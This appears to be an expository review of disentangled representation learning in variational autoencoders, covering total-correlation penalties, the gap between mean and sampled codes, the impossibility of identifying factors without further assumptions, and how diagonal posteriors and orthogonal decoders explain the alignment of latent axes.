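Chen and colleagues estimate $q(z)$ from the batch itself. A code usually has a high density under the posterior of the image that produced it and a density near zero under most others, so a random batch that lacks this image would give far too low a value. Their estimator therefore always includes it. For a batch of M images,

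$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(z)]\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}q(z_i|x_j),$$

where $z_i$ is a draw for image $x_i$. The result is still too low on average, but it needs no second network and no extra settings.

Kim and Mnih claim that FactorVAE gives higher disentanglement scores than the β-VAE for the same reconstruction quality. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on dSprites and synthetic 3D faces using MIG, a score they introduced in the same paper. As β rose, the β-VAE lost too much information for its code to be useful, while the β-TCVAE kept a higher score and a better fit to the data. The β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG of the methods tested, although about half of its runs could still do poorly. On photographs of faces, its dimensions did not always encode single concepts. For example, one produced glasses at one end and a moustache at the other.

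Chen and colleagues found that FactorVAE did worse than the plain β-VAE on dSprites. FactorVAE's loss is equivalent to that of the β-TCVAE, so the objective can't be the reason. They used fully connected layers, with which they say FactorVAE performs badly, and they note that its discriminator method tends to underestimate total correlation.

Some evidence suggests that the total correlation term is the one that matters. Chen and colleagues averaged over 40 random initialisations at each β and found that β-TCVAE settings with lower total correlation had a clearly higher MIG. The relation was weaker for the β-VAE, as expected if it reaches a low total correlation partly by discarding information. However, this is a correlation across values of β, and β changes other things too. They also found that removing the mutual information penalty altogether made no significant difference, so the harm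 seems to come from weighting it well above 1 rather than from including it in the loss.

Both methods assume that the factors are independent. When Chen and colleagues sampled two factors of the face dataset unevenly, so that some combinations were up to four times as likely as others, good runs became rarer for every method, though the β-TCVAE still performed best.

DIP-VAE, by Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2018), takes a cheaper route and penalises covariances. It adds to the VAE loss the term

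$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2+\lambda_d\sum_i(C_{ii}-1)^2,$$

which pushes a covariance matrix C towards the identity. In DIP-VAE-I, C is the covariance matrix of the means. In DIP-VAE-II, it is that of the sampled codes. Neither version penalises a dependence like the one in the coin-flip example.

### Correlated means behind uncorrelated samples

All these methods except DIP-VAE-I act on the sampled codes, but users read the means. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested whether making the sampled codes independent also makes the means independent. They trained more than 12,000 models with ten latent dimensions, covering six methods and seven datasets, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. They fitted Gaussians to the sampled codes and to the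 means and computed the total correlation of each.

As the regularisation grew stronger, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, and that of the means generally rose. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) reports the comparison for each dataset and names FactorVAE as an exception to the fall in the samples' total correlation. This is odd because FactorVAE's loss penalises total correlation directly, but an underestimate of total correlation may explain it.

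Part of the result is arithmetic. The noise can only lower correlations, so the means must score at least as high as the samples on this measure. How far apart the two can be depends on the amount of noise, as the example from above shows when one varies it and keeps the correlation of the means at 0.8:

| | Little noise | Much noise | Nearly inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each mean | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
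| Variance of the noise | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.9999 |
| Correlation of the samples | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.00008 |
| Total correlation of the means, nats | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Total correlation of the samples, nats | 0.49 | 0.013 | about 0 |
| Average KL divergence, nats | 4.61 | 0.22 | 0.0001 |

From left to right, the samples become independent while the relation between the means stays the same. A larger β moves dimensions to the right.

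The table suggests why the total correlation of the means should rise, which the arithmetic does not explain. With little noise, correlation between the means adds an unnecessary 0.49 nats, so removing it lowers the loss by about 2 at β = 4. In a nearly inactive pair, removing it hardly lowers the loss, so the means can take on any correlation. The Gaussian formula ignores scale and therefore counts that correlation in full.

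DIP-VAE-I was the only method whose means kept a low total correlation throughout. Locatello and colleagues find this unsurprising because its loss pushes the covariance matrix of the means to be diagonal. This can't be the whole explanation, because DIP-VAE-II has exactly the same off-diagonal penalty, since the noise does not affect covariances, and its means did not keep a low total correlation throughout. The two versions differ only in the diagonal term. DIP-VAE-I pulls the variance of each mean towards 1, and at that scale a small covariance is also a small correlation. DIP-VAE-II pulls only the variance of the samples towards 1, and an inactive dimension can reach that with noise alone. In the last column of the table, the covariance is 0.00008, so its square adds practically nothing to the penalty.

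### Inactive dimensions as the source

Bonheme and Grzes tested whether inactive dimensions cause the gap, using 9,000 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released. They left out DIP-VAE-I because it regularises the means. They classified the latent dimensions by the noise variance that the encoder outputs. A dimension is active if this variance stays within about 0.1 of zero across the dataset, and inactive (which they call "passive") if it stays within about 0.1 of one. The rest are mixed, which means they are active for some images and inactive for others. A dimension might be mixed if it encodes a feature that only some images have.

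The number of inactive and mixed dimensions grew with the strength of regularisation, as did the gap in total correlation between the mean and sampled representations. For β-TCVAE models trained on a noisy version of dSprites, the total correlation of the full mean representation reached about 2 nats. For the active dimensions alone, it stayed below 0.04 nats in both the mean and sampled representations. Inactive dimensions accounted for most of the difference, and mixed dimensions for a little of it.

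Bonheme and Grzes define active dimensions in a way that almost guarantees their means and samples look alike, since there is so little noise to remove. The more informative result is that the total correlation of these dimensions is low in both, so the pressure towards independence also affects the means in the dimensions that the decoder uses. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret those dimensions, though the evidence covers only correlations and, in a second measure, dependence between pairs.

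On dSprites, a simple classifier given only the inactive means predicted the factors better than chance, and it improved as β grew. Given samples from the same dimensions, it did no better than chance. Bonheme and Grzes also saved a β-VAE every 1,000 steps during training and found that its inactive means were often correlated with active ones, though the strength of the correlations kept changing. They suspect that this is a by-product of how neural networks train, but have no full explanation. One plausible cause is that the encoder computes all the means from the same hidden units, so a dimension whose weights are very small but not zero still weakly reflects what the others encode.

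Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, tested how useful these faint copies are for classification. They ranked the dimensions by the entropy of their means, which is high when the means vary a lot across the dataset, and trained classifiers on the top few, then on progressively more. With the raw means from models trained on smallNORB (photographs of toys), accuracy stopped rising once all the active dimensions were included. When they first rescaled the dimensions to a common size, accuracy kept rising a little as they added inactive ones. They conclude that collapse is often a matter of scale and does not remove all information.

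This is consistent with the KL penalty's limit on information, which applies to sampled codes, where noise of variance 1 hides a signal with a standard deviation of 0.01. The means have no noise, so even variation this small remains readable and may slightly help a classifier. Someone who wants each dimension to stand for a separate property should remove the inactive dimensions before rescaling, because rescaling would enlarge such a signal a hundredfold and make a faint copy of the active dimensions look like a separate dimension.

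## Why independence alone cannot identify the true factors

Even if training makes the active latent dimensions exactly independent, the code can still mix the factors. Two factors are enough to show this.

### A rotated code

Suppose a simulator draws an object's size $s$ and hue $h$ as independent standard Gaussians and renders an image from them. One possible code keeps $s$ in the first latent dimension and $h$ in the second. Another keeps their normalised sum and difference:

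$$u=\frac{s+h}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad v=\frac{s-h}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both $u$ and $v$ have variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of $s$ minus half the variance of $h$, which is zero. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means independence, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that computes $s=(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h=(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ and then renders as before produces the same images with the same probabilities.

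A latent traversal would show the difference between the two codes. Raising $u$ by 1 with $v$ fixed raises size and hue by 0.71 each, so the object grows and changes colour at the same time. But both codes match the prior exactly and have zero total correlation. The new axes are rotated 45 degrees from the old ones, and a rotation by any other angle would also preserve both properties. With ten latent dimensions, a rotation is specified by 45 such angles.

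Long before neural networks, statisticians knew this problem from factor analysis, which explains observed variables as linear mixtures of uncorrelated Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it partly by counting. With two observed variables and two factors, the mixing matrix has four entries, but the covariance matrix of the data has only three distinct entries, which leaves the factors' rotation angle undetermined.

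A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions of the data. A simulated coin can be a model that is not identifiable. The program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can determine μ itself. A better optimiser would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method that fits it.

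### Factors that are not Gaussian

In the linear case, independent component analysis (ICA) solves this problem by assuming that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Suppose size and hue are uniform, so their values fill a square. Their sum and difference then fill a square standing on its corner. When the sum is at its maximum, the difference must be zero, so the two are dependent, and requiring independence rules out this rotated code. More generally, a mixture of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA can find the factors by looking for the least Gaussian directions.

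Even with a non-Gaussian prior, a β-VAE would not have ICA's guarantee of identifying the true factors, because that guarantee relies on linear mixing and a neural decoder can compute nonlinear functions.

Locatello and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem for latent vectors $z$ with at least two dimensions and a density that factorises, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such $z$, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every dimension of $f(z)$ depends on every dimension of $z$. Formally, $\partial f_i/\partial z_j\neq 0$ almost everywhere, for all $i$ and $j$.

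The proof constructs $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, the probability of a value no higher than this one. The results are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard Gaussian value at that percentile.
3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, again one dimension at a time.

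Suppose size and hue are uniform between 0 and 1, and an object has size 0.9 and hue 0.5. Step 1 leaves these values unchanged, and step 2 turns them into 1.28 and 0. Step 3 takes their normalised sum and difference, which are both 0.91, and step 4 turns these into 0.82 and 0.82. If the size drops to 0.5 with hue unchanged, the new code moves to 0.5 and 0.5. Changing one factor therefore moves both latent dimensions, even though the new code fills the square as evenly as the old one over all objects.

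The construction works because steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each dimension separately, which preserves independence, and step 3 acts on independent standard Gaussians, whose joint distribution does not change under rotation. Each derivative of $f$ is nonzero because it is the product of an entry of $A$ and slopes from the other steps, all of which are nonzero.

Locatello and colleagues call the two codes "completely entangled", but even a one-degree rotation meets their condition, although such a small rotation leaves each dimension following one factor almost perfectly. The theorem still matters in practice because a 45-degree rotation, which mixes two factors equally, also meets the condition.

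The theorem needs a density, so it does not cover factors with a few discrete values, such as shape, but the same problem arises for them. Suppose shape (square or heart) and colour (red or green) are independent fair coin flips. A variable that is 1 for red squares and green hearts and 0 otherwise is also a fair coin flip, independent of shape. Together with shape, it describes each image completely. People would find this variable odd, but it has the same joint distribution with shape as colour does.

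### The older result on nonlinear ICA

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved a closely related theorem in 1999. As *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) restates it, any random vector can be transformed into independent standard Gaussians, even if its components depend on each other. The transformation can leave the first component unchanged except for its scale.

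The method makes variables independent one at a time. If large objects tend to be red, it keeps size and replaces each object's hue with its percentile among objects of the same size. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every size, so it is independent of size. The method can start from any variable, so applying the theorem to images would make the brightness of an arbitrary pixel one of the independent components. Khemakhem and colleagues call this conclusion absurd. It follows because independence constrains the components very little when the transformation can be any function.

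The 1999 theorem is more general because it also covers dependent variables. Locatello and colleagues start from independent ones and describe their main novelty as explicitly constructing two codes in which every dimension of one depends on every dimension of the other. They expected a similar result for priors with dependent dimensions. Khemakhem and colleagues get one by combining the two ideas. They transform the latent vector into independent Gaussians, rotate it, and transform it back. So no prior solves the problem if it is the same for every image.

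### The argument against the β-VAE

Applied to the β-VAE, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training uses only the images, with no information about the factors behind them.
2. For any decoder whose latent dimensions match the factors, there is another whose dimensions mix them and which gives every image the same probability.
3. The codes of both decoders match the prior equally well.
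4. Therefore neither the data nor the prior can favour the decoder that matches the factors.

More images do not help, because both decoders generate exactly the same dataset, and a representation that is disentangled for one must be entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as nearest-neighbour classification converges to the right answer with unlimited data.

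Raising β does not help identify the true factors either, if the encoder can output any distribution. When the decoder's latent space is rotated, the best encoder, proportional to $p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$, rotates with it. The reconstruction term and the KL divergence stay the same, so the original and rotated codes have the same loss at every β. The encoder of an actual β-VAE can only output independent noise in each dimension. A rotated code may need correlated noise, so the two codes can have different losses. Any preference for the true factors must come from a restriction like this one, not from the independence of the prior.

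The theorem leaves open whether β-VAEs can disentangle factors. It covers arbitrary generative models and proves that a mixed alternative exists, but not that training would find it as often as the original. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a method can exploit through inductive biases, assumptions that make it prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. They argue that a bias in the model is not enough by itself. It can make training settle on one kind of code, but that code matches the true factors only if the data suits the bias.

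A general preference for simple decoders would not be enough to identify the true factors, at least with a Gaussian prior. The rotated decoder differs from the original by one matrix multiplication. If its first layer is fully connected, that layer can absorb the matrix without extra units, and even the sum of its squared weights stays the same.

### Information that removes the ambiguity

One way to make the factors identifiable is to restrict the decoder, as linear ICA does. Another is to give the method more information than a set of unrelated images provides. Cunningham (2026) points out in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* that restrictions on the decoder may be wrong for the data, and that the extra information is not always available.

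**Auxiliary variables.** Khemakhem and colleagues let the prior depend on a second observed variable, such as a class label, the time of recording or a sound that accompanies the image. The factors must be independent for each value of this variable, and their distributions must change with its value.

For example, suppose the images come from two studios. Size has variance 0.5 and hue has variance 1.5 in the first studio, and these variances are swapped in the second. The covariance of the normalised sum and difference is then −0.5 in the first studio and +0.5 in the second. Pooling the images cancels these covariances, but a method that requires independence within each studio can still reject the rotated code.

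Ruling out every nonlinear mixture takes more than two groups. The theorem assumes that different latent vectors always give different images before independent noise is added. It also assumes that each factor's distribution belongs to an exponential family (a broad class that includes the Gaussians) with $k$ parameters that vary between groups. For $n$ factors, it requires at least $nk+1$ groups that differ in sufficiently varied ways. Ten Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change have $k=2$, so they require at least 21 groups.

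If these conditions and some smoothness requirements hold, a model that fits the data perfectly recovers each factor in its own latent dimension, though the dimensions may be reordered and each may be stretched separately. An important exception is when the factors are Gaussian and only their means change between groups. A rotated code is then still independent within every group, so the ambiguity remains.

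Khemakhem and colleagues named the resulting model iVAE and tested it on simulated data. They generated five factors in 40 segments of 1,000 samples, with variances that changed between segments, and mixed them with a four-layer network. For iVAE, the correlation between each factor and its matching latent dimension averaged above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did not recover the factors well. The experiment is a useful check of the theory but not a fair comparison of the models, because the data were built to suit iVAE and only iVAE received the segment labels.

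The guarantee is less secure for actual images. It assumes unlimited data, successful training and an encoder that can represent the true posterior. The theorem also does not cover discrete observations, such as the black-and-white pixels of dSprites. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that it did, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery is possible for discrete observations too.

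The order of frames in a video can help identify the true factors even without labels. Suppose size and hue vary independently over time, with a correlation between successive frames of 0.9 for size and 0.1 for hue. Their normalised sum in one frame then has a correlation of 0.4 with their normalised difference in the next. A method that requires different latent dimensions to be independent across frames, as well as within them, can therefore reject a code that uses this sum and difference as its dimensions. It could not do so if both factors had the same correlation over time.

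Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, uses slow changes in the factors' distributions instead. It cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to identify which segment each data point came from. To do this as well as possible, the network must learn how each factor's distribution changes. The method is guaranteed to recover a linear mixture of the factors after each has been transformed separately. Linear ICA can undo the mixture if there are very many segments and their distributions are suitably random. Khemakhem and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic when there are few segments.

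They also found a case where the method fails in practice. When the network could identify the segment from the average of one observed variable, it classified the points accurately without separating the factors. iVAE, which has to model the whole distribution of the data, still recovered the factors.

Someone might know that two images show objects of the same size without knowing the size itself. Requiring one dimension to stay constant within such pairs rules out the rotated code, because changing only the hue in that code changes both dimensions. If the other factors vary freely within the pairs, the constant dimension can depend only on size.

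However, pairs that share size do not identify hue. A code could store hue unchanged for large objects and with its sign reversed for small ones. The stored hue would still be a standard Gaussian independent of size, and the code would still keep size constant within each pair. Pairs that share hue but differ in size would rule out this code, because its stored hue can change within a pair. Recovering both factors in this example therefore requires both kinds of pair, and even then each factor is recovered only up to a rescaling.

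If the learned code could differ from the true one only by a rotation or reflection, two images with known size and hue would normally be enough to identify that rotation or reflection. If the two codes could differ by an arbitrary function, no finite number of labelled images would be enough. For example, rotating each code by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the standard Gaussian unchanged, and the angle can be zero for the labelled images and 45 degrees for most others.

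A few labels guarantee that a model recovers the true factors only under assumptions about how smooth or simple the code is, as in ordinary supervised learning. Khemakhem and colleagues wrote that they knew of no proof of identifiability for VAEs trained with some labels. Labels also let the user identify which latent dimension is size and which is hue. Pairs do this too if the user knows which factor each pair shares, but unlike labels, they don't show which actual size or hue each position along a dimension represents.

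## Why the latent axes often line up with the factors anyway

Rotating the latent code can change an actual β-VAE's loss, because the encoder can only output independent noise in each latent dimension. This means the posterior for each input has a diagonal covariance matrix. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, assume that VAE designers adopted this restriction mainly for computational convenience, which is why the title says "by Accident".

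### What a rotation costs

Suppose two directions in the linear example have variances 9 and 1, and the effective noise $\beta\sigma_x^2$ is 0.1. The best posterior for an image has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 9/0.1 = 90 along the first direction and 1/0.1 = 10 along the second. If the latent axes follow these directions, the best posterior has independent noise along each axis, so the encoder can output that posterior exactly.

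Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees, and the decoder with it. The precision matrix of the best posterior changes from

$$\begin{pmatrix}90&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}50&40\\40&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries mean that the noise in the two dimensions should be correlated, which the encoder cannot express. The diagonal Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence to this posterior has precision 50 in both dimensions, and the divergence that remains is

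$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{50\times 50}{90\times 10}=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2500}{900}\approx 0.51\text{ nats per image.}$$

The encoder has to use noise with a variance of 0.02 in every direction, but the best posterior has a variance of 0.011 along the strong direction and 0.1 along the weak one. The strong direction therefore gets too much noise, and the weak one gets too little, which raises the KL penalty while barely improving reconstruction.

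For a ratio $r$ between the two variances and a rotation by an angle θ, the cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{(r-1)^2}{4r}\sin^2 2\theta\right).$$

β does not appear in this formula, because it lowers both precisions by the same proportion. As long as both dimensions stay active, β only multiplies the cost when it enters the loss. With variances of 9 and 1, a rotation of 10 degrees costs 0.09 nats and one of 1 degree costs 0.001, so the incentive to correct a small misalignment is weak. If the variances are equal, every rotation costs nothing and the axes are arbitrary.

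Rolínek and colleagues tested this last case. They drew two factors uniformly from a square, embedded the square linearly in three dimensions and trained β-VAEs with a linear encoder and decoder. They measured disentanglement with a variant of MIG that also handles continuous factors. With both factors on the same scale, the score averaged 0.51, and different runs settled at different angles. When one factor had 1.2 times the scale of the other, the score rose to 0.76, and at 1.5 times it reached 0.98. The variances in those two cases differ by factors of 1.44 and 2.25. The penalty for a 45-degree rotation is then only 0.017 and 0.080 nats, so even a small penalty can evidently align the axes when nothing counteracts it.

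### Factors that contribute differently

Burgess and colleagues had already proposed this mechanism informally. They hypothesized that a β-VAE finds latent components that contribute differently to the reconstruction term, and that such components tend to be features people regard as different in kind.

Burgess and colleagues described two pressures that would give each factor its own dimension. Under a strong KL penalty, the posteriors of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes cannot distinguish which of two images produced a code. This mistake increases reconstruction error least if images with neighbouring codes look alike. A new factor can then spread out smoothly along an unused dimension without disturbing the others. Burgess and colleagues say that this pressure alone would not stop the axes from rotating. The other pressure comes from the posterior's diagonal covariance.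 If an object's position needs to be encoded more precisely than its rotation, the encoder can only do this by putting them in different dimensions.

This hypothesis does not easily explain the results for horizontal and vertical position. In the capacity experiment on dSprites, the two received equal shares of the KL divergence. The linear argument would therefore predict arbitrary axes for them, yet Higgins and colleagues found one dimension for each. A nonlinear decoder can explain why the axes still line up with the two factors.

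### Local orthogonality

Over the small region of latent space that one image's posterior covers, a smooth decoder is roughly linear. Its Jacobian $J$ describes its behaviour there: column $c_j$ is the change in the image per unit of latent dimension $j$. Noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$ in each dimension adds an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\epsilon\|^2=\sum_j\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2.$$

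When the noise is small, the KL term depends on it almost entirely through $-\sum_j\ln\sigma_j$, so fixing the KL term fixes the product of the variances. The error is then smallest when every dimension contributes equally to it, and this minimum grows with the product of the column lengths. That product is at least the volume of the box that the columns span, with equality only when the columns are perpendicular. Rotating the latent space can change the lengths but not the volume, so the error is lowest for a rotation that makes the columns perpendicular.

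Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that maps $(x,y)$ to $(4x+y,\,-3x+y,\,5x-y)$. The squared column lengths are 50 and 3, and the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{150}\approx 24.5$, in units set by the KL budget. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the error rises to 52.4. (The original columns are only nearly perpendicular. A slightly different rotation would bring the error down to 23.2.)

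Their main theorem is that at every minimum of this noise-induced error, the decoder's columns are orthogonal at every data point. It assumes squared error and a "polarised regime", in which each latent dimension is either very precise or inactive. They optimise the noise variances and local rotations directly and hold the rest of the model fixed. The theorem therefore shows that one part of the loss favours orthogonal columns, but it doesn't prove that a trained network ends up with an orthogonal decoder. The polarised regime seems to be common, since in their experiments the polarised approximation came within 3% of the true KL term early on and stayed there for at least 90% of training.

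The nonlinear account can explain why horizontal and vertical position separate. If positions are uniform over a square and the code matches the Gaussian prior, the decoder must stretch each dimension unevenly, so that one unit of latent movement shifts the shape further near the middle of its range than near the edge. For a shape that is central horizontally but 1.48 standard deviations from the centre vertically, a small step in the horizontal dimension moves it three times as far as an equal step in the vertical one. If a one-pixel shift changes the image equally in both directions, the local variances are in the ratio 9 to 1, and a 45-degree rotation again raises the loss by 0.51 nats. Averaged over the whole square, the increase is about 0.31 nats when the noise is small. The linear networks in the equal-scale experiment could not stretch their dimensions this way.

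The most direct test is to remove the restriction to a diagonal covariance. Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder outputs a full covariance matrix, so that rotating the latent space doesn't change the objective. On dSprites, the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor a KL term. Their measure of how far the decoder is from orthogonal rose from 0.76 to 1.73, compared with 1.86 for a random decoder. Among repeated runs of the ordinary β-VAE, those with more nearly orthogonal decoders also had higher disentanglement scores.

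In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) made a similar comparison with an even more flexible posterior. They replaced the diagonal Gaussian with a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns simple noise into almost any distribution, and kept the architecture and training procedure the same. Over ten seeds, the average MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D, and four other disentanglement measures also fell on both datasets. A flexible posterior can match the prior more closely, so if independence separated the factors, the scores should have risen. Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that the diagonal posterior matters, at least on these datasets.

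Simon and colleagues credit two other works with formally proving the link between the diagonal posterior and orthogonality. In their summary of *Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022), the diagonal posterior makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian orthogonal. When the noise is close to zero, the decoder approximately inverts the encoder, so the columns of the decoder's Jacobian become orthogonal too. The other proof is in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024).

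### When the strongest directions are not the factors

An orthogonal decoder need not have one factor per dimension. Suppose size and hue are independent with variance 1 and change the image by the same amount, but their effects on the pixels have a cosine of 0.5. The principal directions of the data are then the sum and the difference of size and hue, with variances 1.5 and 0.5. With a diagonal posterior and an effective noise of 0.1, the loss is 0.14 nats per image higher for a code that keeps size and hue in separate dimensions than for one that stores their sum and difference.

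If this account is right, β-VAEs succeed on benchmarks because the factors in those datasets happen to change the images in nearly orthogonal directions. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) similarly attributes disentanglement to an accidental correlation between the chosen factors and the distances between images under the reconstruction loss, rather than to the regularisation term or any special design. That may go too far, since making the posterior more flexible also removes much of the effect. The alignment seems to need both a suitable dataset and the diagonal posterior.

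In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested the role of the data by changing the images slightly while keeping the factors the same. They first trained β-VAEs several times on the original images and picked the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. On Shapes3D, the low-scoring runs tended to mix wall hue and orientation in the same way, with hue encoded as the angle around the origin in a plane of two latent dimensions and orientation as the distance from the origin.

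Zietlow and colleagues then froze the encoders of the chosen runs and kept feeding them the original images. A third network took the true factors of each image and produced a small change to add to that image. The decoders continued training, but now learned to reconstruct the altered images from the frozen encoders' codes. Meanwhile, the third network learned to produce changes that made the altered images easy to reconstruct from the mixed code and hard to reconstruct from the disentangled one. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size to the original images.

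They trained each method with ten seeds on every version. Two of the methods use the order of images in a sequence: SlowVAE, a VAE whose prior expects few factors to change at a time, and PCL (permutation-contrastive learning), which is not a VAE. The average MIG scores were:

| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
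|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The Shapes3D result is convincing. Every VAE lost more than half its score on the altered images and none lost any from random noise, so the structure of the change caused the drop. PCL's scores show that the factors could still be recovered, though PCL had the advantage of seeing images in order. The evidence is weaker on dSprites, because noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score by more than half as much as the alteration did, and it lowered FactorVAE's score by more than the alteration did. Zietlow and colleagues think the noise hides the faint differences that factors such as rotation make in dSprites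 images.

The size of the drop also depends on the measure. The alteration lowered the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement score on Shapes3D from 0.73 to 0.43, but noise also lowered it, to 0.56. Changing the regularisation strength did not generally restore the MIG. Large increases partly restored it, but only once models began to have fewer active dimensions than there were factors.

High scores on the standard benchmarks therefore depend partly on how the images were drawn. A dataset with the same independent factors, and images that look almost the same, can make the method fail. The images were altered specifically to cause this failure, so the result does not show how often real images have the same problem. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the helpful structure of the benchmarks.

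### Colour axes in text-to-image models

In October 2026, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues published some evidence from natural images in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*. They looked for colour in the VAE codes that modern text-to-image generators work on. The VAE is trained beforehand, with a β of about 10⁻⁶ and extra losses for visual quality. Colours in natural images have known decorrelated directions: brightness and two "opponent" axes, red–green and blue–yellow. If VAEs follow the principal directions of their data, these axes should appear in the code.

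The codes are grids with several numbers, or channels, at each position, so a traversal adds the same amount to one channel at every position. In models that Santamaria and colleagues trained with only three channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two followed the opponent axes. In models with more channels, a single channel usually shifted a mixture of colours, and several channels could shift similar colours. The same was true of the 4- to 32-channel VAEs in Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two families of image generators. Santamaria and colleagues could recover the three colour directions in these VAEs only by applying principal component analysis to how the decoded colours responded to each channel.

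They also approximated each encoder by a matrix fitted to a million small image patches. In all five published VAEs they examined, the patterns the encoder responded to most strongly included light–dark ones and two opponent colour directions. Small shifts in a channel changed only the colour, but larger ones also altered edges and textures, so the separation from other content was only partial.

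The three-channel result fits the account of Rolínek and colleagues, but plain autoencoders with three channels lined up with the same axes. Plain autoencoders have no posterior noise, so the diagonal covariance cannot explain their alignment, and something else in the architecture or the training must favour those directions. The small β also doesn't show how much the diagonal posterior contributed in the VAEs. It means that rotating the latent axes barely changes the loss, but the linear networks of Rolínek and colleagues aligned almost perfectly at a β of 10⁻⁴, since what counts as small depends on the scale of the reconstruction error. The study is better evidence that colour directions in natural images appear in latent codes than that each one gets its own channel.

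### Concepts as orthogonal effects

Simon and colleagues turn the orthogonality of effects into a definition. For them, concepts are factors that change the data in perpendicular directions, wherever one starts. If $f$ maps the factors $z$ to the data, this means

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}=0\qquad\text{for all } i\neq j,$$

at every point. A more technical condition adds that any interaction between factors must already show when they vary one at a time. Concepts may be statistically dependent under this definition. Hair length and gender, for example, are correlated but can still be two concepts.

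Orthogonality alone does not determine the factors. A ball's position on a field can be given by two straight coordinates or by a distance and an angle, and both pairs have orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues prove that the factors become identifiable, up to reordering and a separate stretching of each, under either of two further assumptions:

- **Independent factors:** the factors are statistically independent and at most one of them is Gaussian.
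- **Dependent factors:** every combination of factor values within some bounded range is possible, even if some combinations are rare.

On a rectangular field, the second assumption selects the straight coordinates, because some combinations of distance and angle would put the ball off the field. If the ball could only reach a slice of a ring, the same assumption would select distance and angle. The examples in the dataset therefore partly determine what counts as a concept.

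These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. The theorem allows any decoder, but these results assume a restricted one, which rules out the alternatives constructed in the theorem's proof.

Simon and colleagues tested the results with normalising flows, models that compute the exact probability of each data point. They generated data from 3, 6 or 9 factors, independent or dependent, using two kinds of orthogonal mapping. They trained flows with and without a penalty on non-orthogonal columns, 30 times per setting, for 720 models in all. All the models fitted the data about equally well. The flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery, whether or not the factors were independent. This confirms that a good fit is not enough to recover the factors and that orthogonality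 can make recovery possible, but the data were built to satisfy the assumptions. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high-dimensional data remains an open problem.

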